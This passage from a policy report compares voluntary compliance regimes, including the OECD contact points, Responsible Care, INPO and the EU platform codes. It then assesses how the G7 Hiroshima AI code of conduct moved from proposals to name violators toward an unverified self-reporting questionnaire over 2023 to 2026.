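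The American contact point normally issued no findings on whether a company had observed the OECD Guidelines. In the OECD's sample of complaints filed from 2011 onwards and closed by 2018, it made recommendations in 11 cases, as many as any other contact point, but issued no findings. Across all countries, 37 cases contained a finding. The company had observed the Guidelines in 19 of them and had not in 12, and the result was mixed in six.

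The American contact point was among the 35 of 48 that issued no findings. In the rest of the G7, the contact points of Canada, France and the United Kingdom each found at least one company in breach. Italy's cleared companies but found none in breach, and Germany's and Japan's issued no findings.

The reasons for the American practice are harder to establish than the practice itself. According to a summary by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, critics in 2010 accused the US office of avoiding cases, often because of "parallel proceedings" elsewhere or a missing "investment nexus". Those are grounds for not pursuing a complaint, and they do not explain why the office would withhold its conclusion on one it does pursue. A likelier reason is that the office works as a mediator. The Centre's *U.S. NCP Final Statement UAW-IndustriALL and Nissan North America, Inc* records that it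 offered both sides voluntary mediation when two union organisations complained about Nissan in 2014.

The OECD guide gives arguments against findings without attributing them to particular governments. A mediator who may later act as judge can lose the trust of both sides. Companies that expect a verdict may defend themselves instead of looking for a solution, or refuse to share documents. Some contact points also worried that companies would sue them and that they had too little evidence to reach reliable conclusions. The business group that advises the OECD agreed that findings would discourage companies from taking part.

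OECD Watch, which speaks for campaign groups, argued the opposite, that a company has more reason to negotiate if refusing could end in a public finding. It reported a strong correlation between contact points that issue findings and those that achieve agreements, but the guide gives no figures. Companies in the sample did have something to gain from settling, since only two of the 36 cases that ended in agreement through a contact point included a finding of breach. Some contact points also drew conclusions about companies that stayed silent. When a gold-mining company operating in Tibet sent no information, the Canadian contact point concluded that the company had not shown its conduct to be consistent with the Guidelines.

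Withholding findings may not help companies, either. The guidance tells contact points to identify the parties in their statement when talks fail, so an American company can be publicly named alongside an unresolved accusation. More than half of the 37 findings elsewhere cleared the company completely, a benefit that an innocent company in the United States would not get from the contact point.

### Looking for a consistent American position

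The United States does not oppose all international naming, since Summers praised two lists in a single month. A change of party partly explains why the American response varied. The Bush administration reversed Clinton's policy on tax havens within months, but it kept working with the FATF, which added six more countries to its list in June 2001. The contact point's practice continued in cases closed under both Barack Obama and Donald Trump.

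O'Neill offered a principle that could separate the two lists. He said governments may insist on the information they need to enforce their own laws but should not tell other countries how to tax. The distinction is real because bank secrecy in one country helps people break the law in another, while a low tax rate alone does not. The principle does not apply to the contact point, because no foreign government judges anyone there.

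Washington issued no findings through the office it runs itself, so control over the process does not explain the pattern either. If it had mainly feared losing control to foreigners, it should have been most willing to issue findings there.

Who gets named is a better explanation, since the FATF targeted other governments, while complaints to the US contact point commonly concern American companies or operations in the United States. But American officials are willing to embarrass American companies that break domestic law, as OSHA's press releases show. The United States has published other countries' failures through international bodies and its own companies' violations of American law, but has avoided official findings that a company breached a voluntary international standard. A G7 list of AI developers that broke the code of conduct would make such findings, so the opposition reported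 in 2023 had a precedent.

Three cases are too few to prove a rule, especially when they differ in both subject and who is named. Germany and Japan also avoided findings against companies, which suggests that the reluctance is not uniquely American. The tax-haven case is another reason to be cautious about predictions, because less than a year after Summers called the list "a crucial step," O'Neill attacked the project behind it.

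## Voluntary company codes with and without outside checks, 1985 to 2025

The G7 code, unlike the OECD Guidelines, applies only to companies that accept it, so codes that companies can join or leave are a closer comparison. The chemical industry's code is unusually well documented because American plants had to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined.

### Responsible Care without inspectors

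In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole chemical industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The industry responded with Responsible Care, a programme that began in the mid-1980s and had versions in 45 countries by 2000 (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop). The main American trade association adopted it at the end of the 1980s and made it a condition of membership.

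The American version had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but they didn't require specific results. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it set its own target, and a drive to save office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association said it would expel persistent offenders, but it had never done so. It relied on embarrassing slow members in front of other executives, which one of its board members called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

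King and Lenox tested whether this was enough, using Toxics Release Inventory data from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for a plant of a given size and line of business, and judged each plant by how far it was above or below that figure.

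Large and well-known companies were more likely to belong to the programme, since they had the most reputation to lose, but so were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. This is adverse selection, in which a scheme attracts the participants its organisers least want because they benefit most from membership. A company with a poor record gains respectability from joining, and some evidence of good intentions if it ends up in court after an accident. If nobody checks its conduct, it gives up little by joining, and outsiders can't distinguish it from a careful member. More innocent explanations are that dirtier companies also had the most to learn from the others, and that members may have reported their emissions more accurately.

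Members also reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox were therefore fairly confident that the programme hadn't sped up improvement, but much less sure that it had slowed it. Meanwhile, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half, so the association could truthfully have advertised large reductions even if its code had caused none of them.

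Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion from 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the effect of joining from the kind of company that joins, they looked for influences on a company's decision that did not directly affect a particular plant's pollution. In an earlier version, they gave the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade the whole company to join without giving it a direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and installed it in Louisiana.

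They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, compared with an average yearly fall of 4% across all the plants. The earlier version measured pollution per employee and found no average reduction, and only some of its calculations showed increases, of 7% to 9%. The size of the estimated harm depends considerably on the method, but neither version found that the code reduced pollution.

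For accidents, by contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) used similar data from the same period and estimated that membership prevented about three a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. Matching members with similar non-members reduced the estimate to 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure is an improvement, and it happened without outside checks. A likely reason is that an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while neighbours breathe most of the routine emissions. Similarly, a frontier AI developer has its own reasons to prevent theft of its models, but weaker reasons to fund research into harms that would fall on outsiders.

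### Free riders inside and outside the code

Responsible Care seems to have done more for the industry's reputation than for its emissions. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after the programme began. Companies that had never joined could share that benefit. In 1990 only about 130 of the companies that King and Lenox studied were members, although those members owned around a third of the plants.

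Free riders can also join a code and do very little. They damage its credibility more than companies that stay outside, because each member that ignores the code makes membership a weaker sign that the others follow it. If the careful members conclude that their work mostly protects the reputation of the rest, they may leave. But *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, a study of ten years of chemical industry data, found that companies stayed mainly to preserve a programme that helped the whole industry, rather than to get benefits reserved for members. A few large companies with a lot at stake can apparently keep a code going despite free riders, though that doesn't make it effective.

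Expelling members may reduce adverse selection. Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade-association programmes and found that those with a history of expelling members avoided attracting the worst polluters. With only four programmes, some other difference between them could easily explain the result.

### What the certifiers certified

Responsible Care's members were supposed to be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, phoned 192 of their facilities with nine questions about those policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. The association introduced voluntary reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25% of facilities were willing and able to share the information the programme required. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*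 (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes both tests, which the campaigners ran without any legal powers.

In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited auditing firms visited the company's headquarters and some of its facilities. Audits began in 2005, every member had to complete one by the end of 2007, and certificates lasted three years. But the auditors certified a management system, meaning the company's procedures for setting goals and checking its own progress. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company could pollute heavily and still pass.

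In the final version of their study, Vidovic and colleagues (2019) compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. Across 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, they found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used the same approach for accidents at 1,136 facilities and also found no significant effect.

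Certification may still have helped despite these results. Serious accidents are rare, which makes a modest improvement hard to detect. Members also knew from 2002 that auditors were coming, and if they started cleaning up then, a comparison that treats 2005 as the start would miss some of the benefit. Andrew King, whose research had helped embarrass the industry, was more hopeful in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, an essay for the Tuck School of Business. He pointed to evidence that members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that evidence came from an article published in 2005, when the audits had barely begun, so it can't show the effect of the audits.

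The chemical industry's experience is therefore strong evidence against relying on self-reporting to reduce pollution, but weaker evidence about outside checks in general. The industry tried only one kind, a check of companies' procedures that led to a certificate rather than a public finding that a company had broken the code.

### INPO and the nuclear operators

American nuclear operators accepted much closer inspection than the chemical companies did, on the condition that the public would not see the results. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. In 2007 it had 27 members and about 360 staff, and the industry lent it more than 600 people in one year for short assignments such as plant inspections,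 according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007).

INPO's teams inspected all 104 American reactors every 24 months, as Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reported after the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Ho Nieh, who chairs the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), has called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The inspected company receives a written report and a numerical score, and INPO then checks whether it has fixed the problems. Both sides must keep the report confidential.

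The score still reaches people whose opinion matters to the company. Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes an annual meeting at which INPO's head showed the assembled chief executives each utility's latest score by name. According to INPO, the details of a plant's evaluation stay private even within the industry, so executives may learn that a competitor did badly without learning why. The company is not named publicly, but a small audience that understands the score sees its bad result. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," Michael Morris, who then ran the utility American Electric Power, told Claims Journal (2010).

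He had reasons beyond embarrassment. If a member ignores INPO, INPO's head can go to the company's board, and INPO can ultimately suspend the company. By 2007 it had never needed to suspend a member, but it said that a suspended utility would have trouble getting insurance. The industry's mutual insurer and the NRC's on-site inspectors can read INPO's evaluations, and the inspectors can verify that a company has reported serious problems. King and Lenox record that INPO twice gave its assessment to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. In most places, a frontier developer that fell out with its trade association would face no comparable regulator.

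INPO's figures show that the industry improved greatly. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 median output was above 91% of the maximum, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and industrial accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. Every operator joined, however, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered severe damage to the lid of the reactor vessel that regular private inspections had not prevented. INPO itself attributed the damage partly to a poor safety culture.

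Secrecy also made it harder for the public to learn about safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC had skipped about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the operators. One concerned relief valves that could leak and disable a safety system. People living near the plants had no easy way to learn that the regulator had considered the problem important enough for a notice. The GAO recommended publishing such notices even if they repeated INPO's warnings. It found no evidence that the NRC was substituting INPO's evaluations for its own inspections.

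The arrangement depends on companies believing that one accident would ruin them all, and newcomers may not believe this. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another hoped to join that year, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies had never built a reactor, so they hadn't yet seen what INPO might do for them.

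### Removal from the UN Global Compact

The United Nations Global Compact, open to companies since 2000, publishes the names of those it expels but does very little checking. Members promise to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and, since 2004, corruption, and must publish regular reports on their progress. The Compact marks a company that misses its reporting deadline as "non-communicating" and expels it if it still doesn't report. By early 2011 the Compact had expelled more than 2,000 companies.

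That is a lot of companies to name under a voluntary code, but a missed report reveals little about how a company treats its workers. The rule removes members that joined to use the logo and then forgot about the code. It does much less to prevent adverse selection, since a company that joined to improve its image has a strong reason to keep filing reports.

### The European codes and Twitter's departure

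The European Commission came closer to publicly naming companies that broke their commitments with its code on illegal hate speech, which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube accepted in May 2016. They promised to review most valid complaints within 24 hours and remove illegal posts. The code had no penalties, but the Commission checked compliance by asking campaign groups and public bodies across the EU to spend several weeks reporting posts they considered illegal and recording how the companies responded. It then published each company's results.

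In the first round, in late 2016, the companies removed 28% of the reported posts. The rate rose to 59% in 2017, 70% in early 2018 and 72% a year later. It was still 71% in 2020, then fell to 63% in 2021 and was 64% in 2022.

The early improvement was large, but it can't be attributed to publicity alone, because Germany passed a law in 2017 that threatened social networks with fines of up to €50 million for failing to deal with illegal posts. The rate is also an imperfect measure of good conduct, because the monitors chose which posts to report and a company might have had good grounds to keep some of them. A company could also raise its rate by deleting lawful posts whenever anyone complained.

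Companies responded differently to having their scores published. In 2020 Facebook removed 88% of reported posts and YouTube 80%, but Twitter removed 36%. YouTube fell to 59% the following year and recovered to 90% in 2022. Twitter did worse than both in all seven rounds and was still at 45% in 2022. Repeatedly having the lowest official score of the three evidently wasn't enough to bring it into line with the others.

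Twitter went further in May 2023 by leaving the EU's separate code on disinformation. Signatories to the 2018 code had agreed in June 2022 to a stricter version with detailed reporting. When the first reports came out in February 2023, the Commission publicly criticised Twitter's because it lacked data and had no information on the company's commitments to fact-checkers.

Checks make a code more demanding, and a company that dislikes the results can leave. Twitter left the code after criticism from Brussels, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Elon Musk had bought the company in October 2022, cut most of its staff and changed its approach to moderating posts, and he might have left the code anyway. Twitter lost little by leaving. It gave up a reporting duty and took some bad publicity, whereas a nuclear operator that left INPO would risk its insurance.

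Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner responsible, replied that Twitter's obligations remained, referring to the Digital Services Act, an EU law that would apply to the largest platforms from August 2023, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In 2025 the EU brought both codes into that law's framework. Signing them is still voluntary, but a large platform that doesn't sign must find another way to reduce the risks the law covers. If it does sign, the auditors who must review it each year also check whether it kept its commitments under the code.

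X, formerly Twitter, accepted the revised hate speech code in January 2025 but stayed out of the disinformation code. That same month, Google told the Commission that it would drop the disinformation code's fact-checking commitments before the code gained its new legal status, though it remained a signatory to other parts. Legal backing had made it harder for companies to escape scrutiny altogether, but they could still withdraw from particular commitments they disliked. The EU later attached a voluntary code for general-purpose AI to a binding law in much the same way.

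## The G7 code: from a proposal to name violators to self-reporting, 2023 to 2026

The European Commission could publish each platform's removal rate under its hate speech code without asking another government. But a G7 code required the agreement of the United States, which had just negotiated its own set of commitments with the largest American developers and wanted other countries to adopt them.

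### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven American companies accepted eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models before release, to help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. (Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.) They also promised to report publicly on what their models could and couldn't do, and to research the risks to society. No one outside the companies was responsible for checking whether they kept these promises, although researchers later scored the companies on them.

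G7 leaders had launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May. According to Deutsch and Nardelli, the Biden administration pushed the other governments to adopt the July commitments. It also wanted regulation at home but could do little without Congress. American officials therefore came to the talks with company promises and no law to back them up, while the EU's AI Act was nearly finished.

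### The October report and the adopted text

Bloomberg published Deutsch and Nardelli's account on 6 October 2023. The news agency had seen a draft of 11 guidelines, including outside testing before release, public reports on safety evaluations, watermarks on AI-generated content and investment in safety research. Much of the draft resembled the White House commitments. The governments disagreed mainly about what should happen after a company accepted the guidelines.

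The evidence for the draft is stronger than for that disagreement, because Bloomberg had a copy of the text but relied on unnamed people for the negotiating positions. Bloomberg did not report which side Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took, whether France, Germany and Italy supported the EU's proposal, or why the United States opposed oversight. The reporters warned that the contents and timing could still change. They thought the governments might agree the following week, but the G7 did not adopt the code until 30 October.

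The adopted code has two sentences on monitoring. In the first, the G7 governments only "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools. In the second, they encourage companies to support monitoring mechanisms "which we may explore to develop", wording that makes even the mechanisms sound optional. Neither sentence gives anyone the task of checking compliance, but the governments did encourage companies to set up their own "self-assessment mechanisms".

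The talks seem to have changed the guidelines themselves less. The adopted code includes outside testing, public reports, watermarking and safety research, though it can't be compared line by line with the draft, which Bloomberg only summarised. The EU also kept the word "monitoring", which mattered because it gave the G7 a basis for further work the following year. Another sentence allows governments to implement the actions "in different ways". This suited both sides, since the EU could go on legislating and the United States could rely on promises.

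On 1 December the G7's digital ministers endorsed a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) describes its four parts: an OECD background study, 12 principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, the code for developers, and joint projects on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content. The code's two sentences on monitoring were unchanged. After seven months of talks, the G7 had agreed on a list of good practices and intended to monitor them, but had not settled how.

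### Why the United States objected

The documented American position is only that Washington wanted other governments to adopt its voluntary commitments and had limited power to regulate without Congress. Neither is a stated reason for opposing checks, so any explanation is an inference.

One plausible explanation is that the White House commitments had no outside check, so adding one to the G7 code would have subjected the same companies to closer scrutiny from an international body than from their own government. American officials may also have worried that companies would refuse to sign a code that could embarrass them, just after the White House had persuaded them to promise anything. Most of the companies at risk of being named were American. The State Department's practice of issuing no findings against companies under the OECD Guidelines suggests that officials were already uncomfortable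 with this kind of publicity.

A general dislike of government oversight is a less convincing explanation, because on the day the G7 adopted the code, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the federal government their safety test results. His administration may have objected to foreign officials or the public seeing the information, or to both, but the Bloomberg account is too brief to tell which.

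### From Trento to a questionnaire

Italy took over the G7 chair in 2024, and the ministers returned to monitoring at a meeting in Verona and Trento that March. An annex to their declaration, *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, set out a plan to "identify, develop, and introduce" monitoring tools, which was firmer than the October promise to develop proposals. But the tools would cover only organisations that committed to the code voluntarily, and would track its "application", a milder word than "compliance". The ministers also wanted to understand the code's "impact and effectiveness", which would be hard to judge from companies' descriptions of themselves.

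A more demanding system still seemed possible. CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct*, a 2024 paper from a Washington think tank with funding from the Japanese government, called the 11 actions too vague for developers to subscribe to or implement. It recommended turning them into tasks that somebody could monitor and enforce. Members of the European Parliament had told the think tank that they wanted a more detailed G7 code to count towards compliance with the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. That would have given companies a concrete reward for meeting a standard outsiders could check. The G7 would have had to finish by about February 2025 to fit the EU's timetable. Instead, it left the 11 actions as they were and had the OECD write questions about them, while the EU drew up a separate code.

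The OECD designed the questionnaire with help from a task force of 17 organisations, which it lists in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were all members, which means many of the companies that would fill in the questionnaire helped to design it. The other members included SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' risk management, and France's national testing laboratory. At Trento, the ministers had asked for monitoring but had not asked anyone to verify what companies reported, so it would be unfair to conclude that the companies kept verification out.

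From 9 July to 6 September 2024, 20 organisations from 10 countries tested a draft of the questionnaire. None came from France or from Italy, which was running the process. The OECD presented the results to the governments on 18 September, and the G7 then set out the remaining work. The OECD would compare the questionnaire with existing ones to avoid duplication, shorten it, build an online form and propose a brand that participants could use, but the plan did not include checking anyone's answers.

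The final version was ready by 23 December, according to the Italian G7 Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024). In a December entry on its *News & Updates* page, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications called it a mechanism for checking "the status of compliance" with the code. By the launch on 7 February 2025, the ministry described it as a mechanism for checking and reporting the code's "application". The change may be accidental, since these are English versions of Japanese announcements, but the later description is closer to what the OECD had built.

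### What companies have to answer

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. Companies answer most of them in their own words and at any length.

| Section | Questions | What companies describe |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk identification and evaluation | 8 | How they classify risks, test models before release, use outside experts and receive reports of problems |
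| 2. Risk management and information security | 8 | How test results affect their decisions, and how they protect model weights, personal data and copyrighted work |
| 3. Transparency reporting | 5 | What they publish about their models' abilities, limits, test results and training data |
| 4. Governance and incident management | 8 | How risk management fits into the organisation, how they train staff, and how they record and share incidents |
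| 5. Content authentication | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with an AI system or looking at its output |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | What they spend effort on, including safety, labelling of AI content, and social and environmental risks |
| 7. Human and global interests | 4 | What they do for digital literacy, the UN's development goals and other public benefits |

The first four sections contain most of what a safety inspector would want to know, but even there, companies mainly describe their procedures. For example, a company has to explain how it documents its response to an incident, but not how many incidents it had or how serious they were. It also doesn't have to list which of the 11 actions it failed to follow, so it could answer every question honestly without disclosing its worst failure of the year.

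At the end of the questionnaire, the company ticks a box confirming that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. The OECD does not verify them. A false answer could still lead the FTC to act, but the agency would first have to discover that it was false.

### What a reader can verify in OpenAI's report

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which the OECD published that April, is one of the more informative reports from a frontier developer. In it, OpenAI says that before releasing GPT-4o it worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries or territories. The link for more detail leads to the model's system card, which OpenAI also wrote, so a reader can confirm that the two accounts match but not that OpenAI fixed the worst problems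 the testers found.

The names of outside partners are more useful. OpenAI says that two independent research groups, METR and Apollo, tested its o1 model, and that it also worked with the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. Readers can look for these organisations' own accounts, and a false claim would be risky because the organisations could contradict it. But OpenAI promises to report outside testers' findings in its system cards only "where possible and relevant", which leaves it plenty of room to decide what to include.

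Other answers offer much less to check. OpenAI writes that it tests unreleased models in environments that meet "high security standards", which it explains are its own internal standards. It says it measures how often it flags a model's output, but gives no figure. It also filters out websites it has identified as hosting pirated material before it collects training data, but doesn't list them. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of its security could help a thief. An inspector could examine such details in confidence, but a company answering a public questionnaire must either publish them or leave them out.

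The most important answer concerns OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities. If OpenAI rates a model's capability as "High" in a risk category it tracks, it must put safeguards in place before release. If the rating is "Critical", it must do so before developing the model further. Anyone can read this policy and could complain if OpenAI released a model it had rated High without announcing any safeguards. But OpenAI assigns the rating and judges whether the safeguards are good enough. To show that OpenAI had broken the policy, an outsider would probably need the test results and internal records of the decision, and might have to interview the people who made it.

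Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is much shorter. Most of its answers send the reader to a section of the company's Transparency Hub, a website that describes its safety practices. This saves Anthropic the work of repeating what it already publishes, but the company can edit the hub at any time, and the copy on the OECD's site then no longer shows what it reported in April 2025. In one of the few direct answers, Anthropic writes that it publishes a system card or an addendum with each model release. This claim is among the easiest to test, because a single release without either would disprove it.

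### Who reported in the first round

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025 and had published 25 by the end of the year. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed by mid-April or a few days later. Amazon had also promised to take part, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. It filed on 31 October.

Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have never appeared on the OECD's list of reports. Meta's absence is more striking because it had accepted the White House commitments and sat on the task force that helped design the questionnaire. Mistral AI, France's best-known developer, was also on the task force but did not report in the first round. No Chinese developer has reported.

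Most of the other participants were not frontier developers. They included Japanese telecommunications companies, a Romanian firm and a preparatory school in South Korea. The code's title refers to organisations "developing advanced AI systems", but the G7 allowed many other kinds to endorse it. Broad participation helps to spread good habits, but it also makes the number of participants a poor measure of how many of the most powerful models the framework covers.

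### What the reports revealed

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed 20 of the reports. In its announcement, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure, and described increasingly sophisticated testing, including the use of AI tools to study how models behave. According to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025), the analysis also found that larger developers tended to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole, while smaller ones concentrated on specific risks and shared information through client contracts.

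All of these findings come from what the companies wrote about themselves. A company with a large policy department can probably describe its risk assessments more impressively than a company with nine employees, even if its practices are no better. The G7 code's influence is also hard to judge. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that the reports varied widely and that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on their approach. Some of the practices they reported under the voluntary code may therefore owe more to binding EU law.

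*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough outside review. It covered 24 reports and added interviews and a survey with 110 responses. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published it with the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with details of particular systems, and one focused on specific models. Some wrote as developers and others as users of somebody else's AI, so the reports were hard to compare even on the same question.

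Bogen and colleagues found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described red teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave results such as error rates, and they often failed to distinguish current practices from plans. The companies under the most public scrutiny had the resources to write detailed answers, but they sometimes gave less detail than others and pointed to their own published documents. Bogen and colleagues are generally favorable to the framework and call it a significant advance. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are donors to Brookings, and one co-author had moved to Amazon by the time the review was published, but its criticisms apply equally to those companies' reports.

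The process had some value inside companies. For *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 participants, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Many said that writing the report had made different departments work together and examine their own procedures. This resembles the finding that Indonesian factories benefited from learning about their own emissions. However, some interviewees had mostly reorganised information that was already public, so outsiders learned little from their reports.

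### The Canadian and French presidencies

Canada chaired the G7 in 2025, after the second Trump administration had begun to oppose international AI regulation more openly. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, reported that the June summit mostly left out the governance of leading AI models. The leaders' statement on AI concentrated on growth and competitiveness. Its main projects were a competition to speed up the use of AI in government and a plan to help smaller businesses adopt it. The OECD kept collecting reports, but the leaders added no way to check them.

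France took over the G7 presidency in 2026 and gave the framework more attention. On 28 May the OECD launched a second version of the questionnaire in Paris, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), the new version was meant to broaden participation, especially among small and medium-sized businesses. More than 50 organisations had already pledged to complete it.

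The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts. Companies first state whether they develop models, build applications on them or use AI systems in their own work. For most questions they then tick boxes from a list and add an explanation. This should address one of the main complaints about the first version, that reports were hard to compare. Readers can now count how many companies claim to use independent red teamers, for example. But a company can tick that box after a contractor's two-day test or after three months of work by a large team with full access to the model.

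Some of the new questions are more probing. Companies have to explain how they decide that a severe risk has become unreasonable, and what controls they place on AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence. They also have to describe who can approve a model's release and what evidence that person needs. An outside checker could compare the answer about approval with the records of a release, if the company allowed it.

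Companies do not have to state whether anyone independent checked the report itself. The Word version of the new form also no longer includes the box where companies confirmed that their answers were accurate. The OECD's website makes each company responsible for accuracy instead.

By late November 2026 the OECD had published 35 reports for the 2026 round, ten more than in 2025. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI filed again, and Google appears to have too. Cohere, a Canadian developer, reported for the first time. Ten of the organisations were French, including RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. There had been no French organisations the year before, so the French presidency seems to have had an effect.

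Only about 20 of the organisations that had made pledges by May were on the list of 2026 reports by then. Amazon, whose previous report was more than a year old, and Mistral AI, which had never filed one, were among those missing. Anthropic filed a report although it was not on the May list of pledges. Nine of the 25 organisations in the first round had not reported again. These companies were late at worst, because the OECD accepts reports throughout the year and the pledge to use the new form had no binding deadline.

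### The steps that are missing

The G7 has built the first two of the five steps from a promise to a published name, and a small part of the fifth. The commitment is rather loose, because a company that files a report describes how its practices relate to the code but doesn't promise to carry out each of the 11 actions. Self-reporting is well developed, and the second questionnaire improved it. The outside check and the finding are still missing.

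The OECD publishes the names of companies to credit them for taking part. Participants can also use the framework's brand, which the OECD says does not certify compliance with the code. Readers can come closest to identifying violators by comparing the May pledges with the reports published by November, as above, but this shows only which companies reported late.

da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, proposed going further just before the Canadian summit. They pointed out that a company could submit false answers, or describe poor safety practices, and still receive the brand. They wanted governments to make reporting compulsory, either by law or as a condition of public contracts and funding. A council drawn from different groups would then assess the reports and publish recommendations. This would supply a regular outside review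 of what companies wrote, but the council would need access to the companies themselves to find out whether it was true. The proposal also stopped short of a public list of companies that had broken the code.

Bogen and colleagues suggested a smaller change. Companies would disclose which parts of their reports an independent auditor had examined, who the auditor was, when the audit happened and what it found. Readers could then tell which claims had been checked and which rested on the company's word. But the company would presumably still choose the auditor and decide which parts to have examined. Even so, readers would learn something from seeing that an important safety claim had not been audited, and the OECD could add the question without hiring inspectors.

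The main objection to any of this is that companies would stop reporting, and there is some evidence for it. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants a set of criteria and a sample ranking of the reports, and some of them objected strongly. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from taking part, or lead them to try to raise their scores at the expense of openness. They recommended giving companies credit for transparency when they report, and handling external audits through a separate system.

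An employee's dislike of being ranked is weak evidence that Google or OpenAI would withdraw. The interviewees spoke for themselves rather than for their companies. They were also reacting to a ranking, not to a proposal to check whether a particular statement was true. Ema and colleagues considered it essential to verify published information.

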